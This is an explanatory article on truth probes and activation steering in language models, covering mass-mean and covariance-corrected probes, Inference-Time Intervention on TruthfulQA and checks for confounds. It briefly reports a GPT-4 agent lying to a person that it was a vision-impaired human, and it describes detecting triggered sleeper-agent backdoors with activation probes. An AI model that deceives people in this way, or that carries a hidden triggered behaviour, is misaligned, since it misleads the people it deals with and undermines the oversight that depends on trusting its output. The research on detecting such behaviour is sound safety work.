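# Mass-mean probes and cross-layer attention probes for truth in language models

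## How a probe reads truth from a model's activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece. As it processes a sentence, it computes many intermediate values, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label for the text, such as "true" or "false", from some of these values. Training the probe does not change the model. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed the method as a way to see what each layer of a network contributes. For some years researchers mostly used it to look for information about grammar, but more recently many have used it to look for information about whether a statement is true.

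Researchers build truth probes because models sometimes write falsehoods even though they apparently have the right information. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) cite a case documented by OpenAI in which a GPT-4 agent told a person that it was a human with impaired vision, while its private notes showed that it was hiding being a robot. A probe might detect such a falsehood even when there are no notes to read. Mass-mean probes and cross-layer attention probes are two designs for this, and both start from the model's activations, which consist of one vector per token per layer.

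### From a sentence to one vector per layer

A model given the statement "The city of Paris is in France." first splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. This statement has about eight tokens, counting the full stop, though the exact number depends on the model. For each token the model looks up a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

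Each layer does two things, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. An attention block gathers information from other token positions, and then a feed-forward block (or MLP) transforms each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector that is already there. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

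$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention block has added its part. So the vector after layer 15 is the original token vector plus everything that fifteen layers have written to it. Components have no other channel across layers and positions, a point that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. That makes the residual stream the natural place to attach a probe.

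Attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The vector over "Paris" can carry what the model has stored about Paris, but it cannot reflect the word "France", which comes later. Only the vectors over "France" and the tokens after it can depend on whether the whole claim is right, so researchers usually read the last token, which here is the full stop. In LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta with 40 layers, the full stop has 40 vectors, one after each layer, and most probes read only one.

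Before training any probes, Marks and Tegmark tested which activations to probe. They gave the model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and saved the activations. Then they copied the saved activations into the Chicago run, one position and one layer at a time, and measured how far each copy pushed the answer towards "TRUE". In LLaMA-2-13B, the copies with large effects fell into three groups: over the city's name, over the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and over the position where the model is about to answer. The end of the statement is the interesting group because it comes after the whole claim but before the request for a verdict.

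They then read the activations over the full stop at layer 15. Vectors over the last word sometimes clustered by that word, so all the statements ending in "China" grouped together whether or not they were true. The larger LLaMA-2-70B stored information over the full stop for city statements but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary. The last token is therefore a default with known exceptions, and it may not be the best default for other kinds of text. EleutherAI, a research group, compared last-token probes with probes that average the activations of all tokens. Averaging did better on one collection of datasets and worse on another.

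### Linear probes, logistic regression and AUROC

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get a score, $z = w \cdot h + b$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes about 0.88. The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies. A direction that separates true examples from false ones is a truth direction, at least for those examples.

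Logistic regression is the standard way to find the weights. It takes activations with known labels and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) argues for keeping probes simple because a probe with several layers can compute the answer itself, which makes it harder to separate what the activations contain from what the probe adds. Even a linear probe has thousands of weights and can memorise its training data. With 15,090 labelled training examples, the paper's unrestrained probes scored 0.087 to 0.202 higher in AUROC on the training data than on new data. Compressing the activations to 512 numbers cut the gap to about 0.01.

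AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value of 0 also means perfect separation, but with the labels reversed. AUROC needs no cut-off between "true" and "false", which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but it doesn't show how well a method does at a particular cut-off. One of Rathmayr and colleagues' probes had a higher AUROC than a text classifier, 0.894 to 0.864, but at the default cut-off of 0.5 it had a lower F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms.

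A mass-mean probe requires no iterative fitting. The researcher chooses a layer and subtracts the average activation of the false examples from the average of the true ones. The probe then scores a new activation by how far it lies along the resulting direction.

A cross-layer attention probe removes that choice. It treats the activations of all layers as a sequence and learns how to combine them. This makes sense if layers differ in their level of syntactic and semantic abstraction, as *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) states. The name is easy to confuse with that of token attention probes, such as EleutherAI's, which learn how to weight token positions, usually within one layer.

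### What "truth" means

Researchers train "truth" probes on at least three different labels, and a probe that predicts one of them need not predict the others.

Marks and Tegmark label each statement that the model reads as true or false, regardless of who wrote it. For example, "The city of Paris is in France." is labeled true. They deliberately leave out question answering, insincere opinions and obedience. This excludes cases where a user asks for a wrong answer and the model follows the instruction by falsely saying that Paris is in Egypt.

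Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, label whether the model's own answers are correct. They give the model a prompt such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and compare its completion with the recorded fact. With such answers, it matters when the probe reads the activations. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes detection before the model has written its answer from detection after it has processed the answer. It also matters who wrote the text. Some experiments use paired examples, in which the model reads prewritten correct and incorrect answers. Others use live generation, in which the model writes the answers and a person or program labels them afterwards. Paired examples take less work, but a probe that succeeds on them may not detect the model's own mistakes.

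Rathmayr and colleagues instead label each response by whether a source text supports it. A model is given some passages, a question and a response, and the response counts as unsupported if any part of it goes beyond the passages. A response that repeats an error in the passages would count as supported. The probed model need not have written the response, since their probe reads one model's activations while that model processes responses written by six others.

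The word "hallucination" covers both wrong answers and unsupported ones, which causes trouble with labels. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, point to correct answers that add a true detail missing from the reference, such as "Paris, on the Seine" when the reference for the capital of France is just "Paris". They had people label 900 answers for factual correctness and found that automatic labellers agreed with the human labels much less than two annotators agreed with each other. For most combinations of labelling model and answering model, agreement improved when the instructions asked for factual correctness instead of support. A probe trained on the wrong kind of label will learn the wrong property, and its test score won't reveal this because the test uses the same labels.

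### Why a high score is not enough

Suppose the labels are right and a probe separates true from false city statements almost perfectly. It may still have found something other than truth. True statements of this kind also tend to be statements that the model finds probable. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement: 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for Spanish–English translations. A probe for probable text would do well on both. Probability is a confound here, a property that goes with truth in the data and could explain the probe's success. (With "not" inserted into the statements the correlations turn negative, −0.63 and −0.89, which gives researchers a way to pull truth and probability apart.)

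Recall is a confound that is harder to spot. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, rather than whether it is right. For example, a model that strongly associates Obama with Chicago may write correctly that he worked there and wrongly that he was born there. To identify answers that rely on recall, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. A large change means that the model was drawing on what it had stored about the subject. On LLaMA-3-8B, detection methods caught wrong answers that didn't rely on recall with AUROCs of roughly 0.86 to 0.93, but the range fell to 0.48 to 0.69 for wrong answers that did, where 0.5 is chance.

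The experiments covered only two fairly small models, so the conclusion may not hold for others. But an average score can hide this kind of failure in any model. The hard cases made up 1,406 of the 8,787 wrong answers. A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 on the easy cases and 0.60 on the hard ones would still score about 0.85 on a test with those proportions.

Barez and colleagues also warn that a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. They add that an activation may contain information that no later layer uses, in which case the probe reads the activation correctly but does little to explain how the model produces its output.

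### Checks on what a probe has found

Random labels can test whether a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from information in the model's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. Each word kept its tag wherever it appeared, so "cat" might always be labelled a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

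| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was a tenth of a point more accurate, and it could memorise nearly everything. Selectivity also ranked the layers differently from accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

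This control has to be adjusted for truth, because truth belongs to a whole statement and there is no single word to label at random. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, noted that it was unclear how to apply control tasks to sentences. One way is to shuffle the labels among the examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict success on a task, shuffling only among activations at the same position in the text. Probes with the real labels beat those with shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another. Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, since *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that it dropped substantially on a randomised model.

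A bigger limitation of random labels here is that they do not expose most confounds. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to length as well as to truth, so a probe that reads only length will still look highly selective. The exceptions are properties that the shuffle holds fixed, such as position in the experiment above.

One way to test this is to train a classifier without activations, using only the length of the text or the text itself, and compare it with the probes. In Rathmayr and colleagues' data, length alone reached an AUROC of 0.712 on question answering, so part of the probes' 0.858 to 0.870 there could come from length. On summaries, length reached only 0.515, against 0.770 to 0.838 for the probes. The text classifier mentioned earlier is a tougher baseline. Over all tasks it reached 0.864 and the probes 0.879 to 0.894, a lead of at most 0.03. This is modest evidence that the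 activations hold information a reader of the text would miss. Averaging the two methods' scores strengthens the evidence. The best combination reached 0.924, which suggests that the two methods make partly different mistakes.

Transfer means training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another, ideally one where the suspected confound is absent or reversed. If a probe trained on statements about cities also separates correct from incorrect Spanish translations, it has learned more than geography. An AUROC well below 0.5 suggests that the probe found a real feature whose relation to truth has flipped. Successful transfer is stronger evidence when the new data differ more from the training data. AUROC fell by only about 0.02 when Rathmayr and colleagues excluded one model's text from training, but the tasks stayed the same. Two datasets can also share a confound. For example, Marks and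 Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" using simple, uncontroversial statements.

Of these checks, only intervention tests whether the model uses the information the probe detects. The researcher changes the activations while the model runs and observes the output. They can add a multiple of the probe's direction, remove the part of the activation along it, or copy in activations from another run, as in the Toronto experiment. If adding a truth direction makes the model label false statements as true, something along that direction affects its answers.

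Such experiments have had mixed results. In Belinkov's account, Giulianelli and colleagues in 2018 used a probe to adjust a language model's activations and improved its handling of subject–verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues in 2021 removed grammatical properties that probes could read well, and found that the model's performance did not necessarily drop much. A null result is hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information in more than one place.

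A probe used only as an alarm can work even if the direction it reads has no causal role in the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. The detector was a difference of average activations, built from generic question-and-answer pairs, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered yes or no. It picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, whether or not the model used that direction. An alarm that relies on a confound will still fail on new data where the confound no longer tracks the harmful behaviour.

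## Shifting activations to make answers more truthful

Researchers first used the difference between average activations on true and false text to change a model's answers, and only later to classify statements. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) found that LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, often answered questions falsely even though a probe on its activations could usually tell true answers from false ones. They reported a gap of 40 percentage points between the probe's accuracy and the model's. To close it, they shifted the activations towards the "true" side while the model was writing.

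The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?" Each question has about three true and four false reference answers, for a total of 5,918 labelled question–answer pairs.

### Finding the heads

The method works on attention heads. Each attention block contains several heads, which run in parallel and each add to the residual stream. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Each head outputs a vector of 128 numbers, while the residual stream has 4,096.

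Li and colleagues ran every question–answer pair through the model and saved the output of all 1,024 heads at the last token. They then trained one linear probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the rest. Many heads in every layer did no better than chance. The best, head 18 in layer 14, reached 83.3%, and most of the information appeared in the early to middle layers. (The paper gives chance as 50%, but false answers outnumber true ones, so always guessing "false" would be right about 56% of the time.)

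A single probe on all the heads together reached 84.4%, barely more than the best head alone. Truth may still occupy more than one direction, because within the best head, another probe restricted to directions at right angles to the original one still beat chance. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) notes that successful steering shows that a direction affects the output, but not how many dimensions the mechanism has. Its search on TruthfulQA found the strongest causal effects with one to five dimensions.

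### Adding the shift

The next step was to rank the heads by validation accuracy and keep the top $K$. During generation, the intervention changes the output of each head $h$ from $z_h$ to

$$z_h' = z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h.$$

A matrix then maps the 128 shifted numbers to 4,096, and the model adds them to the residual stream as usual. $\theta_h$ is the truth direction for that head, and is zero for heads outside the top $K$. $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, so the strength $\alpha$ is measured in standard deviations. The model applies the same shift for every token it writes. Because the added vector never changes, it can be built into the model's bias terms, so the intervention adds almost no computation.

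Li and colleagues had no theory for choosing $K$ and $\alpha$, so they tried a range of values on 81 questions and settled on 48 heads and a strength of 15. Increasing the strength improved performance up to a point and then hurt it. One reason is that a strongly shifted model more often replies "I have no comment", which the prompt allows and TruthfulQA counts as truthful. The main score therefore multiplies the share of answers judged true by the share judged informative. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged the answers.

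The experiment compared three candidates for the direction $\theta$: the weights of the head's own probe, the mass-mean direction (the difference between the true and false averages), and a direction from contrast-consistent search (CCS), which learns from pairs of opposite answers without being told which is true. Each direction was used at its own best strength, and a random direction served as a control.

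| Direction | Strength $\alpha$ | True × informative | True | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 34.7% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 0.06 |
| Mass-mean | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 0.27 |

KL measures how much the shift changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text, with 0 meaning no change. The mass-mean shift scored clearly better than the probe weights, but its KL was more than four times as high. The size of its lead is uncertain because the appendix gives its score a standard deviation of 0.0495 over five runs. That figure is probably a fraction, which would make it about 5 percentage points.

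Choosing heads also mattered. Shifting all 1,024 of them, at the best strength for that setting, gave a combined score of only 35.4%.

### Scores and costs

In the main result, the shift doubled the combined score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. It raised the score of Vicuna, another such version, from 51.5% to 74.0%.

Putting example questions and answers in the prompt improved LLaMA-7B more than shifting its activations did. With 5% of the questions available as training data, the shift raised the model's score from 30.5% to 43.5%, while the example prompt raised it to 49.5%. Using both raised it to 51.4%. Fine-tuning on the same share of questions raised it to only 36.1%.

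Shifting activations had the worst side effects on Vicuna. Its share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, calculated by dividing the combined scores by the shares of true answers. Its KL was 1.41, and its prediction loss on web text rose from 2.63 to 3.36. The side effects were smaller for Alpaca, with a KL of 0.61 and a loss that rose from 2.56 to 2.92.

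The totals also make some of the gain in truthfulness look more impressive than it is. The appendix lists LLaMA-7B's answers with and without the shift, and many improved. The answer about smashing a mirror, for example, changed from seven years of bad luck to "the pieces will break". But the answers that "flipped to true" also include just "Jennifer", given as the name of an actress, and the false claim that Salieri was not a contemporary of Mozart. When Li and colleagues had people check the answers, they found that the automatic judge slightly overestimated truthfulness, but they saw no sign that it favoured either method.

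The multiple-choice results also give reason to doubt that the shift mainly improved the model's access to information it already has. Multiple-choice accuracy measures how often the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones, without writing an answer. In the experiment with 5% of the questions, the share of written answers judged true rose by 17.5 points, but multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%. Better access should have clearly improved both, so the shift may have done more to change the kind of answer the model writes.

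### Why the best classifier need not steer best

A classifier can use any component of an activation that helps it separate true statements from false ones, including components unrelated to truth. Suppose an activation has two components. The first is $t + n$, where $t$ is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and $n$ is noise that depends on the topic. The second is $n$. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves $t$, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. The mass-mean direction is $(1, 0)$, because the average of the second component is the same for true and false statements.

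Suppose that later layers use the sum of the two components. Adding the classifier's direction raises one component and lowers the other by the same amount, so the sum does not change. Adding the mass-mean direction raises the sum by 1. The classifier's direction is useful for reading $t$, but moving along it changes the activation in a way that a real change from false to true never would.

EleutherAI proved a general version of this. Suppose later layers compute truth as a weighted sum $\beta \cdot x$, and assume only that a linear readout with these weights predicts the labels better than a constant guess. Let $\delta$ be the mass-mean direction. Then $\beta \cdot \delta$ is the average readout on true examples minus the average on false ones, which must be positive for the readout to beat a constant. So adding $\delta$ always raises the readout. For any other direction, some weights satisfy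 the assumption but make adding that direction lower the readout. The mass-mean direction is therefore the safest choice when the weights are unknown, though not necessarily the most effective one.

The proof assumes that the model acts on a linear readout that tracks the labels, which can be false. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model, about real places and invented ones such as "Norlandia". The difference of means separated the two perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less and fabricate more. The direction was nearly at right angles to the one that promotes refusal words, with a cosine of −0.06. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) similarly argues that a difference of means fails to steer when it is poorly aligned with the weights that turn activations into word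 probabilities.

Results for other behaviours are mixed. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared mass-mean and logistic regression directions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Logistic regression detected high-stakes conversations better on new data, with an AUROC of 0.774 against 0.737 for the best mass-mean probe. But mass-mean directions steered better. At the strongest setting, they moved the model's yes-or-no verdict on a conversation by 1.34 times the normal gap between low and high stakes (a normalised indirect effect), against 0.32 for logistic regression. Deception showed the same pattern. For sycophancy the pattern reversed, with a mass-mean probe detecting best and the direction from a token attention probe steering best. The reversal may be an artefact, because the sycophantic replies differed from the candid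 ones mainly in their last words, and Bajwa and Poesio never steered with a mass-mean direction taken from the last token. On new data, steering mostly changed the model's verdicts on text it read and hardly changed what it wrote.

### What a test on TruthfulQA leaves open

Li and colleagues used separate questions for finding the heads and directions and for testing, so the model could not score well through memorised answers. But both sets came from TruthfulQA and shared the same categories, question style and answer phrasing. A direction that captured whether an answer sounded like a true TruthfulQA answer would pass the test as easily as a truth direction. This worry is realistic, since *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions.

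They also tested the shift on three other benchmarks, keeping the directions and strength from TruthfulQA. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google searches), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. These gains are decent evidence that the directions capture more than TruthfulQA's style. However, all three tests were multiple choice, and GPT-4 wrote the false options for the first two. The results therefore don't show whether the shift makes free-form answers more truthful outside TruthfulQA, which was the purpose of the method.

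The gains also depend on the model. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, reran the intervention on TruthfulQA with newer models. The combined score rose from 46.2% to 53.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 53.2% to 57.0% on Qwen-2.5-14B, but fell by a point or two on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-32B. Their own method also uses differences of means, but steers at every layer and adjusts each push to the current activation. It raised Qwen2.5-32B's combined score from 55.3% to 84.7%, though MMLU accuracy fell from 82.8% to 75.4%. So the mass-mean direction itself may limit the gains less than the use of a fixed push at a few heads. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also stays within one benchmark, taking both its steering vectors and its test questions from 81 TruthfulQA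 questions.

Successful steering also doesn't show that the chosen heads are where the model represents truth. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated the experiment on Alpaca-7B with 16 heads. The mass-mean shift worked much better at the heads with accurate probes than at random ones, as the original account would predict. But when they used shifts trained to make true answers more likely, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning across the whole model. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own, none of which had high probe accuracy.

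### Steering towards and away from unsupported claims

*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) combines detection and steering, but its probe predicts whether a source text supports a sentence rather than whether the sentence is true. An "observer" model processes the source followed by a continuation that another model wrote. A logistic-regression probe takes as input the observer's residual stream at the end of the last sentence, usually at the full stop.

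They used 1,000 examples each from the news datasets CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. For each article, a GPT-4.1 model wrote a summary sentence that either kept to the facts or added an invented detail. They also built ContraTales, 2,000 short stories whose last sentence may contradict the first. In one, a man who has been bald for ten years goes to the barber for a haircut.

The probe reached an F1 of 0.99 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.97 on XSum. On ContraTales it reached 0.75, compared with 0.66 for a measure of word overlap with the source, and using a larger observer, Gemma-2-27B, raised this to 0.84. On news, the probe worked well at many layers. With Gemma-2-9B, F1 was 0.98 by layer 17 and stayed above 0.95 through layer 37. A probe trained on one news dataset also performed nearly as well on the other, whereas word overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.42.

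The news scores probably overstate how well the probe works. The same family of models wrote the invented details in both datasets from similar instructions, so a probe that had learned to recognise their style would transfer just as well. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may inflate the results. The lower score on ContraTales, where the errors are logical, is likely a better guide to how well the probe detects contradictions.

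They trained a probe on layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and steered the model by adding the probe's direction to that layer once, as the model began a news summary. The direction was the probe's weights, so the experiment does not test the mass-mean shift. They generated 128 summaries at each strength and had GPT-4.1 check them for unsupported claims. It found such claims in 86% of the summaries at +60 and 35% at −60.

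However, the repetition rate rose from under 5% at +60 to 84% at −60. A repetitive summary makes few new claims for a judge to object to, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful summary. The probe may partly detect repetition. When O'Neill and colleagues ran a Gemma-2-9B version on a million passages of unrelated text, the lowest-scoring passages were consistently repetitive.

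## The mass-mean probe and simple true or false statements

Marks and Tegmark classified statements using the difference between average activations, which Li and colleagues had used to change a model's answers. They also tested whether this worked on topics missing from the probe's training data. They chose short claims such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", which a language model is likely to identify correctly as true or false, rather than TruthfulQA's misleading questions. The first version of their paper, from 2023, studied the original LLaMA-13B. The 2024 revision studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and changed the steering experiment and some of the conclusions.

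### The direction and its two probes

Let $\mu^+$ be the average activation over true statements and $\mu^-$ the average over false ones. The mass-mean direction is

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

The plain mass-mean probe projects an activation $x$ onto this direction and turns the result into a probability with the logistic function:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x).$$

The covariance-corrected mass-mean probe adds one step:

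$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which is the covariance of the activations after subtracting $\mu^+$ from every true example and $\mu^-$ from every false one. It describes the variation among examples with the same truth value, such as differences in topic. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which that variation is large. Neither formula has a constant term because Marks and Tegmark first subtract each dataset's average from its activations.

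The corrected probe is a form of linear discriminant analysis, a much older statistical method. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) describes this method as finding the projection with the highest ratio of separation between classes to variation within them.

### An example with two coordinates

Suppose that an activation has only two coordinates. True statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), so truth affects only the first coordinate. The within-class covariance is

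$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This would happen if a statement's topic added the same noise, with variance 1, to both coordinates, and each coordinate also had independent noise with variance 0.25.

The mass-mean direction is (2, 0), so the plain probe uses only the first coordinate. The two averages lie 2 apart, and the standard deviation around each is about 1.12, so they are $d = 1.79$ standard deviations apart. For normal distributions with equal variance, the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.90 here, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

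The corrected probe uses the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\theta = (4.44, -3.56)$, which is proportional to (1, −0.8), so it subtracts 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first. The second coordinate contains no information about truth, but it is correlated with the topic noise in the first, so the subtraction cancels most of that noise. The averages are still 2 apart along the new score, while the variance falls from 1.25 to 0.45. This raises $d$ to 2.98 and the AUROC to about 0.98.

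A true statement might have the activation (−0.5, −1.5). The plain probe gives it a probability of $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$ and classifies it as false. The corrected probe gives it $\sigma(3.11) = 0.96$, because the very low second coordinate is evidence that topic noise has lowered the first.

The correction helps classification but makes the direction worse for steering. To compare directions, Marks and Tegmark scale each one so that adding it raises the probe's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. For the mass-mean direction this means adding (2, 0), which moves the average false statement from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), where the average true statement lies. For the corrected direction it means adding (1.22, −0.98), which moves the average false statement to (0.22, −0.98). The corrected probe gives this point the same score as the average true statement,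 but the first coordinate has moved only 61% of the way, and the second, which is unrelated to truth, has moved almost a full unit. If later layers use the first coordinate to determine truth, the steering affects them less than the change in the probe's score would imply.

The correction can also fail on new data. Suppose the topic noise in another dataset pushes the two coordinates in opposite directions, so the covariance between them is −1. Subtracting the second coordinate now adds noise, and the corrected probe's AUROC drops to about 0.77, while the plain probe's stays at 0.90. This is a reason to use the corrected probe on held-out statements from its own training dataset and the plain probe on every other dataset, as Marks and Tegmark did in 2023.

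### Why logistic regression tilts away from the feature

Marks and Tegmark prove that if the true and false activations follow normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression finds the same direction as the corrected probe, $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, given enough data. In the example, it would also find (1, −0.8).

Activations have thousands of coordinates, so a dataset of modest size is often perfectly separable, and the theorem then has little bearing on what happens in practice. On separable data, logistic regression without a penalty converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. Marks and Tegmark describe how this boundary can also miss the truth feature. Suppose the model represents truth and an unrelated feature along directions that are not at right angles. If the unrelated feature varies among the statements, the direction with the widest margin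 tilts away from that feature, and therefore also away from truth. They suggest that such overlap may be normal in language models, which seem to represent more features than they have dimensions.

Logistic regression can still be a good classifier, because a direction fitted to all the examples can separate the classes better than the line between their averages (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). But it is a mistake to assume that a good classifier's weights show where the model stores the feature.

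*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses two terms from earlier statistical work for this distinction. A *filter* predicts the label from the activation, and a *pattern* predicts the activation from the label. The mass-mean direction is the pattern. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) derives this from ordinary linear regression, where the slope is the covariance of activation and label divided by the variance of the label. If a share $q$ of the statements is true, the covariance is $q(1-q)(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$, so the slope is $\mu^+ - \mu^-$.

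Removing the two directions also has different effects. In the example, deleting the part of each activation along (1, 0) leaves only the second coordinate, where true and false statements have the same average. Deleting the part along (1, −0.8) would stop the original classifier from working, but a new probe trained on what remains would still reach an AUROC of about 0.72. The revised *Geometry of Truth* generalizes this with a theorem by Belrose and colleagues, which shows that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if the class averages are equal. So the mass-mean direction is the only single direction whose removal prevents every linear probe from predicting a two-class label better than a constant guess.

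The corrected probe is also harder to use with real models, because it needs the inverse of a covariance matrix. An activation in LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 coordinates, but the main dataset of city statements has only 1,496 examples. A covariance matrix estimated from so few examples has no inverse, so the researcher has to use a substitute such as a pseudo-inverse or a shrinkage estimate.

### Patching to find the right activations

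Researchers must choose a layer and a token position for each of these probes. In the 2023 version, Marks and Tegmark read the last token at layer 12 of LLaMA-13B, the earliest layer where plots clearly separated true from false statements in all of their datasets. In the revision, they instead used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, as in the Toronto and Chicago experiment. Based on the results, they chose the activations over the final punctuation.

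Patching justifies the choice of activations better than a plot does, because it shows that the model's answer depends on what those activations contain. LLaMA-2-7B showed the same pattern as the 13B model.

However, patching copies the whole vector. An activation over the full stop in the Toronto run may represent the statement as true, but it may also contain the name Toronto, which later layers could compare with Canada. Either would push the answer towards "TRUE". Marks and Tegmark needed many statements on different topics to find out whether these vectors represent truth itself.

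Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to reading only the final token. They argue that information about a statement's truth may appear at the word that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in a statement about Riga, and that the model may not carry it forward to the full stop.

### Statements with the obvious shortcuts removed

The datasets fall into a simple group, which Marks and Tegmark wrote themselves, and a harder group adapted from other researchers.

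| Dataset | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. (true) | 1,496 |
| Spanish–English | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. (false) | 354 |
| Larger than | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. (true) | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | The same comparisons with "smaller" | 1,980 |
| Two cities, "both" | It is the case both that … and that … | 1,500 |
| Two cities, "either" | It is the case either that … or that … | 1,500 |
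| Companies | ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg. (true) | 1,200 |
| Common claims | Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable. (true) | 4,450 |
| Counterfact | Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish. (true) | 31,960 |

The city and Spanish statements also have negated versions of the same size, which add polarity as a complication.

Much of the work went into removing features that could give away the answer. Each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. The wrong countries appear about as often in false statements as in true ones, so an ending like "China" doesn't indicate truth. The pairing suits a difference of averages particularly well because anything the two statements share cancels in the subtraction, as Bajwa and Poesio note about paired data in general. In the statements that join two claims with "both", each half is independently true with a probability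 of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, so the whole statement is true half the time. Marks, who speaks Spanish, went through the words in the Spanish dataset by hand and deleted ambiguous ones.

The harder datasets include ambiguous statements, such as the tomato claim, which is true in botany but false in cooking, and facts a model may not know, such as which industry a company belongs to.

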